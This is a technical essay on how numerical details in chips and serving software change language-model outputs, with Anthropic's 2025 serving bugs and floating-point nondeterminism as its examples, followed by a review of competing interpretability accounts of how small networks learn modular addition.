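Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each kind of chip needs its own optimisations, but the company aims for the same quality of answer from all three.

The earliest bug was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming one-million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests over its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16%. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this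 period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests.

A faulty configuration that Anthropic installed on its TPU servers on 25 August put stray characters into some answers. An optimisation meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English could contain the Thai word for "hello" or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The same models did not show this corruption on other companies' platforms.

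### How the most probable token disappeared

The remaining bug was in the sampling step. Anthropic uses top-p sampling, which excludes very unlikely tokens. The program ranks the tokens by probability, adds up the probabilities from the top until the total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and ignores the remaining tokens.

Suppose the network is given "unhappiness in French?" and assigns "malheur" a probability of 0.90, "tristesse" 0.07, "chagrin" 0.025, and all other tokens a total of 0.005. With a threshold of 0.99, the program draws from the first three. If the software loses "malheur", "tristesse" becomes the most likely choice, with about 70% of the remaining probability. The user would then probably see the French for "sadness", even though the network calculated the probabilities correctly.

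Anthropic had seen a version of this in December 2024. At temperature zero, where the program should always take the most probable token, the TPU software sometimes dropped that token. The cause was a mix of number formats. Claude's probabilities were in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps two or three significant decimal digits, but the part of the TPU that processed them works natively in fp32, a 32-bit format that keeps about seven. To save time, the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could run some operations in fp32 and leave others in bf16.

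Two operations could then rank different tokens first. For example, probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400 differ in fp32, but both round to 0.4004 in bf16. An fp32 operation ranks the first token higher, while a bf16 operation treats the two as tied and may select the second. Anthropic found that such mismatches could remove the top token from consideration, and added a workaround for temperature zero.

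In late August 2025 (the report gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic installed new sampling code that properly fixed the precision problem. The engineers removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed, but it had also been hiding a worse bug. Claude is too large for one chip, so its probabilities are spread over many. Because ranking them all takes time, the software used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the k most probable tokens quickly but allows some errors near the bottom of the list. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, this operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, including lists without the most probable token. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

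Anthropic confirmed the bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as well. They then switched to an exact top-k operation and moved more of the calculation to fp32, which slightly reduced efficiency.

The bug was hard to pin down because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with which operations ran before or after, and with whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not explain this, but one possible reason is how compilers work. A compiler often merges neighbouring operations so that the chip does not have to store the result of one and read it back for the next. A debugging tool that reports an intermediate value can force the chip to store that value, which changes how the compiler arranges the surrounding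 operations. Thompson and Layzell had a similar problem when they tried to observe the signals inside their evolved circuit.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and gave the new version to a small group of users. None of these checks caught the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a stray Thai word appears halfway through a solution but the model still reaches the right result, a benchmark that scores only the result counts the answer as correct.

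Rare faults also have little effect on an average. A fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests would have lowered an average score by less than one point, even if all those requests had failed completely. Anthropic admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and has since promised to run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, where a routing error would show up.

The complaints were confusing because three bugs were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change in load balancing. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers may look at users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the bugs.

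### Rounding and the order of addition

Small differences in a model's probabilities do not require a bug. Bf16 stores a number as a leading 1 followed by seven binary digits, together with an exponent that sets the scale. Between 256 and 512, this is only enough for the even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks 256. If the chip rounds after every addition, the position of the brackets decides the answer:

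(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

Unlike ordinary addition, the floating-point addition that chips perform on rounded numbers is not associative, so grouping the same numbers differently can change the total. Longer formats reduce these errors but don't remove them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders in a 64-bit format produced 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

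A language model adds up thousands of products at a time in each layer, so two programs that group these sums differently will usually produce slightly different logits. These differences may not change the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on four types of chip, fifty times for each setting, and recorded the probabilities as well as the words. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the probabilities varied mainly where they were not close to 0 or 1.

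The softmax function accounts for this. With two candidate tokens, the probability of each depends only on the difference between their logits. Raising that difference by 0.1 moves a probability of 0.5 to about 0.525, but moves one of 0.99 only to about 0.991. Small changes in the logits therefore leave most tokens the same, because the model often has only one serious candidate, for example when it is finishing a word it has already begun. Fu and colleagues found much the same pattern in models from 270 million to 12 billion weights.

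### From a near tie to a different text

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the token probabilities at a point where two answers to the same question begin to differ. In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the first answer continued with "know" and the second with "have".

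The lead of "know" in the first run corresponds to a difference of about 0.125 between the two logits. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the lead may have been a single rounding step.

After the split, the two runs no longer have the same input, so their texts can diverge further for reasons unrelated to rounding. A reasoning model writes a long chain of working before it answers, which gives runs many points at which to split, and a different word early on can lead to a different method and result.

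Yuan and colleagues tested four models of seven or eight billion weights in twelve settings: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They used the same questions and greedy decoding in every setting. In bf16, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or nearly three problems. The standard deviation was 5.74 points with fp16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than bf16, and zero with fp32. For the two models that do not write long chains of reasoning, it was under two points in bf16.

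In fp32, 2.2% of the same model's answers to another set of mathematics problems still diverged, compared with over 90% in bf16. Fp32 also takes about twice as much memory and time as bf16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before each multiplication. This was nearly as stable as full fp32 and used 34% less memory.

AIME'24 is a short test, and the model gave only one answer per problem in each setting, so the nine-point gap between GPUs does not show that its mathematical ability differs by that much. When Yuan and colleagues drew 64 random answers per problem and averaged the results, the model's accuracy in bf16 varied by only 0.37 points across six settings. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, compared the formats directly on a smaller model from the same family and found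 that no format was consistently best. Average scores on the same problems were 29.9% in bf16, 30.9% in fp16 and 28.4% in fp32. Rounding mostly changes which answers are correct, and has little effect on how many are correct over a large number of attempts.

### Thread timing or batch size

Researchers agree that rounding depends on the order of addition, but they disagree about why the order changes. The common explanation is that a GPU runs many threads at once and adds their results in whatever order they finish. Yuan and colleagues say that thread scheduling determines the order, and in June 2026 O'Neill's *Grounded Inference* still gave "dynamic parallel thread execution" as the cause.

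Thinking Machines Lab argues that the varying order in which GPU threads finish does not explain why the answers of language models in use change. Some GPU programs do add results in order of arrival, but a language model normally uses none of them when producing text. The lab multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and the results were identical to the last bit, although many threads ran in parallel.

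His own explanation is that batch sizes vary. A server collects requests from several users and processes them together, and the software picks the fastest way of adding for that batch size. With many requests, each core of the chip can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. With only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software cuts each row into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds the partial sums. For a row containing 256, 1 and 1, one method could give 256 and the other 258. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server would return the same answers. But a user can't control how many other people are sending requests at that moment, so from her side the answers vary at random.

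He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times, at temperature zero, to a model with 235 billion weights. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Next, He replaced the routines for adding with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. All thousand texts were now identical, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving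 program, built on these routines.

This is strong evidence that batch size caused the variation, because the change removed all of it while the threads still ran in parallel. The results of Yuan and colleagues do not count against this explanation, because they varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which can change the planned order of addition even if thread timing has no effect. To test thread timing, they would have had to repeat a single setting with identical batches. Thread timing can still matter in training, where one common operation adds results in the order they arrive.

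It is harder to predict the size of the effect than to identify its cause. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more with larger batches, but Yuan and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams measured different things, since Fu and colleagues used one GPU and changed the other prompts in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues compared different numbers of GPUs. Each team tentatively explains its own trend, but neither explanation would account for both.

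### When rounding errors change the weights

In reinforcement learning, numerical details can affect a model's weights as well as its answers. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program marks them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more probable and those of the worse answers less so. For speed, developers usually use one program to write the answers and another to calculate the weight changes. Both load the same weights, but they give slightly different probabilities to the same token. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists three ways the programs differ: the order of addition in the attention step, the number formats, and the points at which merged operations round their results.

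The method assumes that the answers came from the same probabilities that it is adjusting. When they did not, training can collapse, with the model's scores rising for a while and then falling. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,460 mathematics problems that their starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so that a sound method should eventually reach nearly 100%. In bf16, a standard method peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before falling. With fp16 in both programs, training reached about 99%.

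They call bf16 the root cause of the mismatch between the two programs. Fp16 also has 16 bits, but it uses ten of them for the digits after the leading 1, while bf16 uses seven, so fp16's steps are eight times finer. But fp16 covers a much narrower range of sizes, which is why most developers had moved to bf16. Measured over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, give a reason to doubt that low precision is enough to cause the collapse. They kept the format at bf16 and varied whether each program was compiled. Compiled code merges operations and keeps intermediate values in fp32, whereas uncompiled code rounds them to bf16 at each step. Training was stable when both programs were compiled or neither was, but collapsed when only one was. Training can therefore be stable even with more frequent rounding,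 as long as both programs round in the same places. The programs need not match exactly, though. Qi and colleagues also got a stable run by pairing bf16 training with fp32 answer-writing, although this made the writing nearly three times slower.

Ke and colleagues then changed only a few rounding points in the training program to match the other program. Matching those in the operations that encode each token's position was enough to prevent collapse in all four models they trained, even though it barely reduced the mismatch in some of them. In one model, the average mismatch at the start fell by only 3.4%. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether training will fail. Ke and colleagues also found that the values at the affected points are unevenly spread between neighbouring bf16 numbers, which may give the rounding errors there a pattern that training can amplify.

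The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts are chosen, and so which weights process the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that rounding accounts for most of the small disagreements between the two programs, while different choices of expert make the rare large ones much larger. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to record the experts chosen while the model writes and use the same ones in training.

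Another remedy is to accept the mismatch and correct for it. If the training program gives a token probability p and the writing program gives it q, the correction multiplies that token's influence by k = p/q. Yu and colleagues show that

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)). With ε = 1, k is about 1.86 for a token with p = 0.5, but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. The same numerical disagreement therefore has a much larger effect on tokens the model is unsure about. A few enormous values of k can swamp everything else, so developers cap them, usually at one fixed number. Yu and colleagues instead lower the cap as p rises, so that it cuts off equally unusual disagreements at every level of confidence. On three mixture-of-experts models, their method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks.

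Thinking Machines Lab compared correcting the mismatch with removing it. Training collapsed without a correction and went smoothly with one. It also went smoothly without a correction once the two programs agreed to the last bit.

A full explanation of the final weights in the collapsed runs has to include the software as well as the data and the training method. Someone who knew only the problems, the marking and the update formula would predict that the model would keep improving. Thompson's circuit was likewise shaped by the quirks of the chip it evolved on, but the quirks in these runs come from two programs, and an engineer can remove them by changing a compiler setting.

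### What the weights predict

The weights can explain why the texts about Feynman split where they did. The model had learned his date of birth well enough that no rounding error could change it, but it had also learned two acceptable ways to name his birthplace, with nearly equal probabilities. Given these weights, the batch size and the way the software adds numbers determine which of the two a particular user reads. Because rounding errors can change the wording only at near ties, Fu and colleagues suggest that recording the probabilities from a single run might be enough to estimate how much a model's answers will vary.

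The Thai greeting needs a different kind of explanation, because the same weights gave no such output on other companies' platforms. A researcher who knew only the weights and the output might waste time checking whether the training data contained too much Thai, or looking for a faulty feature inside the network. The obvious first test is to run the same weights with different software, which corresponds to replacing the cash register's steel wheels with brass ones. If the odd behaviour disappears, its cause lies in the implementation.

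An investigator with a copy of the weights can also recompute the probability of every token in a suspicious answer. If a Thai word in the answer has a recomputed probability near zero, that suggests a fault in the serving software. Ordinary rounding could explain a token that was nearly tied for most probable.

The sampling fault would be harder to catch this way. When the program loses "malheur" and prints "tristesse", the recomputed probability of "tristesse" is 0.07, so a correct program would also print it about once in fourteen draws. An investigator couldn't distinguish the fault from chance using a single answer, and would need enough answers to the same question to notice that a word with a probability of 0.90 appeared much less often than nine times in ten.

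## Modular addition: how the account of one small network was revised

If the chips and serving software work correctly, a network's answer depends on its weights and input, and the remaining problem is to find the procedure the weights carry out. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in small networks that learn modular addition. Between 2023 and 2025 they published four main accounts of how such a network adds, and each new one corrected or reinterpreted an earlier one.

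Adding two numbers modulo n means adding them, dividing the sum by n and keeping the remainder. So (5 + 4) mod 7 is 2, and on a clock, where n is 12, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The task first attracted attention in 2022, when Power and colleagues reported that a small network could memorise all its training examples, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right as well, which they called grokking. The task also suits researchers who want to read a network's weights. It has only n² possible questions, so they can check every one, and its mathematics is completely understood, so they have a good idea of what patterns to look for.

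### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, the design most language models use, to add modulo 113. The input was two numbers and an equals sign. After an attention step and a feed-forward step with 512 neurons, the network gave a logit to each of the 113 possible answers. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest.

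They concluded that the network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency f, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πf/n, so its starting vector contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network then adds the angles of a and b with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it compares the result with the angle of every candidate answer c:

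cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This last step needs only fixed weights, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input. The score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. The network computes a score like this for each of several frequencies and adds them up.

Take n = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. Each candidate c gets the sum of cos(2πf(c − a − b)/7) over the frequencies in use:

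| Candidate c | f = 1 only | f = 1 and 2 | f = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The correct answer leads by 0.38 with one frequency, by 1.60 with two and by 3.50 with three. If these scores were the logits, the softmax function would give the correct answer probabilities of about 0.31, 0.59 and 0.85. The neighbours 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2 at f = 1 but low at f = 2, while 5 and 6, the highest-scoring wrong answers at f = 2, score low at f = 1. Extra frequencies matter more when n is large. With n = 113 and a single frequency, the lead is only 0.0015, and in the bf16 number format the two best scores would both round to 1.

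### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues looked for these waves throughout the network. The starting vectors made substantial use of six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts used only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Reading the neurons along those directions gave values close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these formulas accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance in the readings across inputs.

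They then removed each of the five frequencies from the logits in turn, and each removal clearly raised the loss, the penalty a network incurs for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing all the frequencies except those five lowered the loss by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions halved it, whereas deleting just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using waves of one frequency, and accuracy did not change.

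This is far more evidence than most interpretability studies offer, and later work has not overturned the finding that the network calculates with a few frequencies. There is less evidence about how the network computes the products in the trigonometric identities, such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Nanda and colleagues attributed them to the attention and feed-forward steps together, without separating the contributions.

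### Adding vectors

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked what happens when attention can't multiply. Ordinary attention multiplies a vector by an attention weight, and both depend on the input. They trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention, which mixes the two input vectors in fixed proportions and so can only add them. Both networks learned to add modulo 59. The researchers named the angle-adding algorithm the "Clock" and found that the constant-attention network used a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

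The pizza algorithm also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b:

½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each possible answer owns a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The network has to work out which slices the midpoint is in. The midpoint lies at half the angle it needs, and absolute values can double it, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Neurons that set negative values to zero can easily produce an absolute value, because |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). The two algorithms then score a candidate c as follows:

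clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza's score depend on how far apart the two inputs are. With n = 7 and f = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2. The clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. The last score is low because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. A second circle helps, because at f = 2 the score for 6 + 3 rises to 0.90.

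Zhong and colleagues measured how the logits would respond to small changes in the vector for a and in the vector for b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two responses should match, while in the clock algorithm they generally differ. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match, the constant-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%. The logit of the correct answer also varied with a − b in the constant-attention network, as the pizza formula requires, but much less in the ordinary one.

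When the starting vectors were reduced to a single circle, the constant-attention network got about a third of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91%. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100% with three circles. When the constant-attention network had only one circle, the pizza formula reproduced 99% of the variance in its logits, while the clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm for this network, still reproduced 75%.

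Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention set at various levels from constant to ordinary. As attention increased, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some seemed to use both, with a clock on one circle and a pizza on another. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had clean circles. In others, plots of the starting vectors showed lines or looping curves that the researchers did not explain.

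This looked like a clear case of multiple realisation in trained networks. Two networks had learned the same function perfectly but computed it by different algorithms, as the decimal and binary cash registers do. Nobody had chosen either algorithm, and the training examples did not determine which one a network would learn.

### The middle layer as numerical integration

Neither paper had fully explained the feed-forward step. Zhong and colleagues described it in a network without ordinary attention by running through every possible input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected that such a list is as long as what it is meant to explain, and so offers no insight. They also found that Nanda and colleagues had treated the layer as a black box. They explain the layer as performing numerical integration, which means finding the area under a curve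 by adding up thin strips.

Suppose a neuron computes max(0, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)), where the phase φ shifts its wave along the circle. Suppose too that it contributes to the logit of candidate c with the weight cos(wc + 2φ), in which the phase is twice as large. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, observed this doubling in networks without attention that they had trained to add modulo 23. On its own, such a neuron gives a crude and lopsided signal. But the phases of neurons with the same frequency are spread almost evenly around the circle, so each neuron can supply one strip of the area, and together they approximate an integral over all phases from 0 to 2π:

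∫ max(0, cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3) · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The result is the pizza formula, up to a constant. This is a better explanation than a list of inputs because it shows what each neuron contributes and why the network needs many of them. It implies that deleting neurons evenly around the circle should do less harm than deleting the same number from one side, which would leave out part of the area.

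He and colleagues compare the process to a majority vote that cancels the noise of single neurons. For their proofs, they replaced the cut-off at zero with squaring and showed that the network then approximates a "flawed indicator function". An ideal indicator would be high for the right answer and equally low for all others. With squaring and a full set of frequencies, the sum also has false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these are at 3 and 1. The network still gives the right answer, but its second choices result from the mechanism, and nobody could have predicted them from the task alone.

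### Overlapping groups of candidates

Many interpretability researchers hope that networks trained separately on similar tasks will develop similar internal structures. If this universality hypothesis holds, some of the work of explaining one network can be reused for the next. The existence of both pizza and clock algorithms seemed to count against it, since even a change in width could change which algorithm a network learned. Work on other mathematical groups also seemed to count against it. Chughtai and colleagues had proposed a general version of the clock for these groups, but Stander and colleagues found a different mechanism in networks that combine permutations.

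McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, defend the hypothesis by describing the networks more abstractly. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the possibilities to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, the second narrows them to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists. Mathematicians call each list a coset.

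If a wave's frequency divides n, the wave has the same height at regular intervals, so it can pick out a coset. This isn't possible for a prime such as 59, but a wave is still high on some candidates and low on the rest. McCracken and colleagues call the high ones an approximate coset. In the example with n = 7, the wave for f = 1 is positive at 1, 2 and 3, the wave for f = 2 at 2, 5 and 6, and the wave for f = 3 at 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 belongs to all three groups. On this account, every network that learns the task carries out an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. It forms approximate cosets that contain the answer and uses their overlap to select it.

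The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random, the correct answer should lead every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = ½ and δ about 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln n. For n = 113, ln n is 4.7, and Nanda and colleagues had found five frequencies. The agreement is partly luck. McCracken and colleagues admit that it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ suit real networks, and their derivation uses an approximation that is poor for many candidates. Their prediction that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n is more robust. They trained networks with moduli from single figures to several thousand, and a logarithmic curve fitted the counts very well.

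They also tested the account by fitting simple waves to the neurons and replacing the real values with the fitted ones. They did this for many combinations of training settings, with ten random starts for each. Most combinations passed, meaning that all ten networks stayed at 100% accuracy. In transformers with several layers, neurons after the first layer also needed terms in cos(w(a + b)). When n was 66, which has many divisors, all kinds of network tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. This is good evidence for a connection with the remainder theorem, because the clock and pizza formulas give no reason to expect a preference for divisors.

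The same analysis explained the lines and looping curves. Each plot had combined two components of the starting vectors that belonged to different frequencies, so a circle could not appear. But the researchers could not explain why a network with one hidden layer and no trainable starting vectors learns every available frequency, about n/2 of them, or why adding either another layer or trainable starting vectors cuts the number to a handful.

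The account applies widely because it uses a very permissive definition. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, and that the proof is short because they chose a powerful definition. Any network made of sinusoidal neurons therefore fits the account. The informative results show that trained networks do consist of such neurons, how many frequencies the networks use, and which frequencies they tend to use.

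### A disc in the clock network

In December 2025 an overlapping team went further and denied that clocks and pizzas differ in the way Zhong and colleagues had claimed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, studied the sums that enter the first layer of neurons, before the cut-off at zero. For a neuron made of simple waves, the sum is

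cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R)

with one phase for each input. They considered all the neurons of one frequency together. If φ_L and φ_R are equal in every neuron, two numbers determine all the sums, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are the coordinates of the pizza's disc. If the two phases vary independently, four numbers are needed, and they trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock's circle, on which all pairs with the same sum share one point.

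They then downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as their main examples and looked at one frequency in each. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance and formed a disc. A network that simply adds the starting vectors gave the same result. A network that receives the vectors side by side, without adding them, needed four dimensions and formed a torus.

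To check that these were typical cases, they trained 703 networks of each kind and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. If a neuron's phases are equal, its activation should peak at a = b, once the different frequencies are on a common scale. Networks with constant and ordinary attention gave very similar distributions, both concentrated near a = b. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

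Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' conclusion is too strong for some of their own results. In networks with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons also contain a term that depends on the sum a + b, so they don't have the simple wave form the proof requires. The paper describes attention as a weak extra source of non-linearity. The difference between the 703 networks with constant attention and the 703 with ordinary attention was small but statistically significant. On the older test, which compares the responses to changes in a and b, the two kinds still differed considerably on average, although the test could not classify every network. The evidence supports a common disc, with some additional processing in networks that have ordinary attention. This evidence is also observational, while the case for two algorithms included an intervention.

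The disc and the torus are different ways to represent the inputs, so multiple realisation still holds in a reduced form. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened torus, and suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either one general shape or a flattened version of it.

### How the structure forms

All these accounts describe finished networks, but to understand grokking we also need to know how the structure forms during training. Nanda and colleagues used their five frequencies to track this. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies kept in its logits, and how well it did on its training examples with those frequencies removed.

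For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training examples, and removing the five frequencies did no harm because it wasn't using them yet. From then until about pass 9,400, its performance on the training examples relied more and more on the five frequencies, although the test loss hardly moved. Over the next few thousand passes, the network lost what it had memorised and its test loss suddenly dropped. The general mechanism had therefore been developing long before it was visible in the network's answers.

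Weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training, seems to drive the change. A procedure that works for every pair needs smaller weights than a store of memorised answers, so shrinking favours it. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how Varma and colleagues tested this idea. They treated memorising and generalising as competing circuits and predicted two effects, then found both. A network that generalises can lose that ability if training continues on too few examples, and with a borderline number of examples a network can generalise late and only partly.

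*Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that experiments soon found grokking in other networks besides transformers, which some researchers had suspected were the only ones to do it. The measurements that Nanda and colleagues used are less general, because a researcher can make them only after working out the finished mechanism. The measurements also could not predict when the drop would come.

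The frequencies a network ends up using depend on its random starting weights. He and colleagues proved for a simplified network that frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner is the one that starts strongest with its phases best aligned. In their account of grokking, a distorted version of this competition first helps the network to memorise, and weight decay then removes the noise and sharpens the waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that such theories analyse the weights as waves from the outset, and that showing waves can solve the task does not explain why training finds them. It tries instead to derive the waves from statistics of the training examples.

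The dispute over the clock hardly affects this history. The network has to build up the same few frequencies whether it adds angles or vectors, and the measurements track those frequencies.

### What the earlier tests could not separate

The clock account could be wrong even though it predicted the right answers and passed every ablation that Nanda and colleagues tried, because most of those tests would have given much the same results for the pizza algorithm. Both algorithms use a few frequencies and ignore the rest, so removing frequencies cannot distinguish them. Both also end by comparing an angle with the angle of each candidate answer, so the final matrix looks the same.

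The improvements in loss are also weaker evidence than they seem. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)), the test loss fell to a fifth of its original value. That sum is largest when c is the right answer, for every pair a and b, so it would do well whatever procedure the network had used.

Nanda and colleagues' formula for the neuron readings leaves out a − b, and it reproduced at least 93% of the variance. If the readings had followed the pizza formula exactly, the same fit could have reproduced only 8/π² of the variance, or about 81%. So that network's neurons were not computing a pure pizza. This is compatible with a disc at the neurons' input, and with the extra terms that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found in networks with ordinary attention. Nanda and colleagues' description, in which attention and neurons share the multiplication,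 may therefore be roughly right for their network. Their more specific claim, that attention has already produced the summed angle before the neurons start, looks wrong.

McCracken and colleagues argue that accounts that disagree in this way differ only in how detailed they are. A programmer can search a graph level by level using either of two data structures, and it is the same search. In the same way, clocks and pizzas can be two implementations of one abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues cite Marr's levels in support and place their approximate remainder theorem at the computational level. That seems too high. For Marr, the computational level would be modular addition itself and the reasons for it, and a method of narrowing down candidates with several waves is already an algorithm.

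The reply works for the remainder account, which is compatible with either a clock or a pizza. Similarly, the decimal and binary cash registers both add column by column and carry. That description predicts that a broken carry will spoil some sums, but not which ones. The remainder account predicts how many frequencies a network will need for a given n, but not that a network reduced to one circle will fail on 6 + 3 and succeed on 1 + 1.

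Changing the level of detail at which the network is described does not settle whether ordinary attention produces a clock, because the two sides make conflicting claims about the same vectors. A patching experiment could test these claims directly. In the example with n = 7 and f = 1, a researcher would take the attention step's output for 6 + 3 and insert it while the network processes 1 + 1. Both sums equal 2 modulo 7, so if the network uses a clock, the two outputs are identical and nothing should change. If it uses a disc, the outputs lie in the same slices at different distances from the centre, and the score for 2 should drop from 1 to about 0.22.

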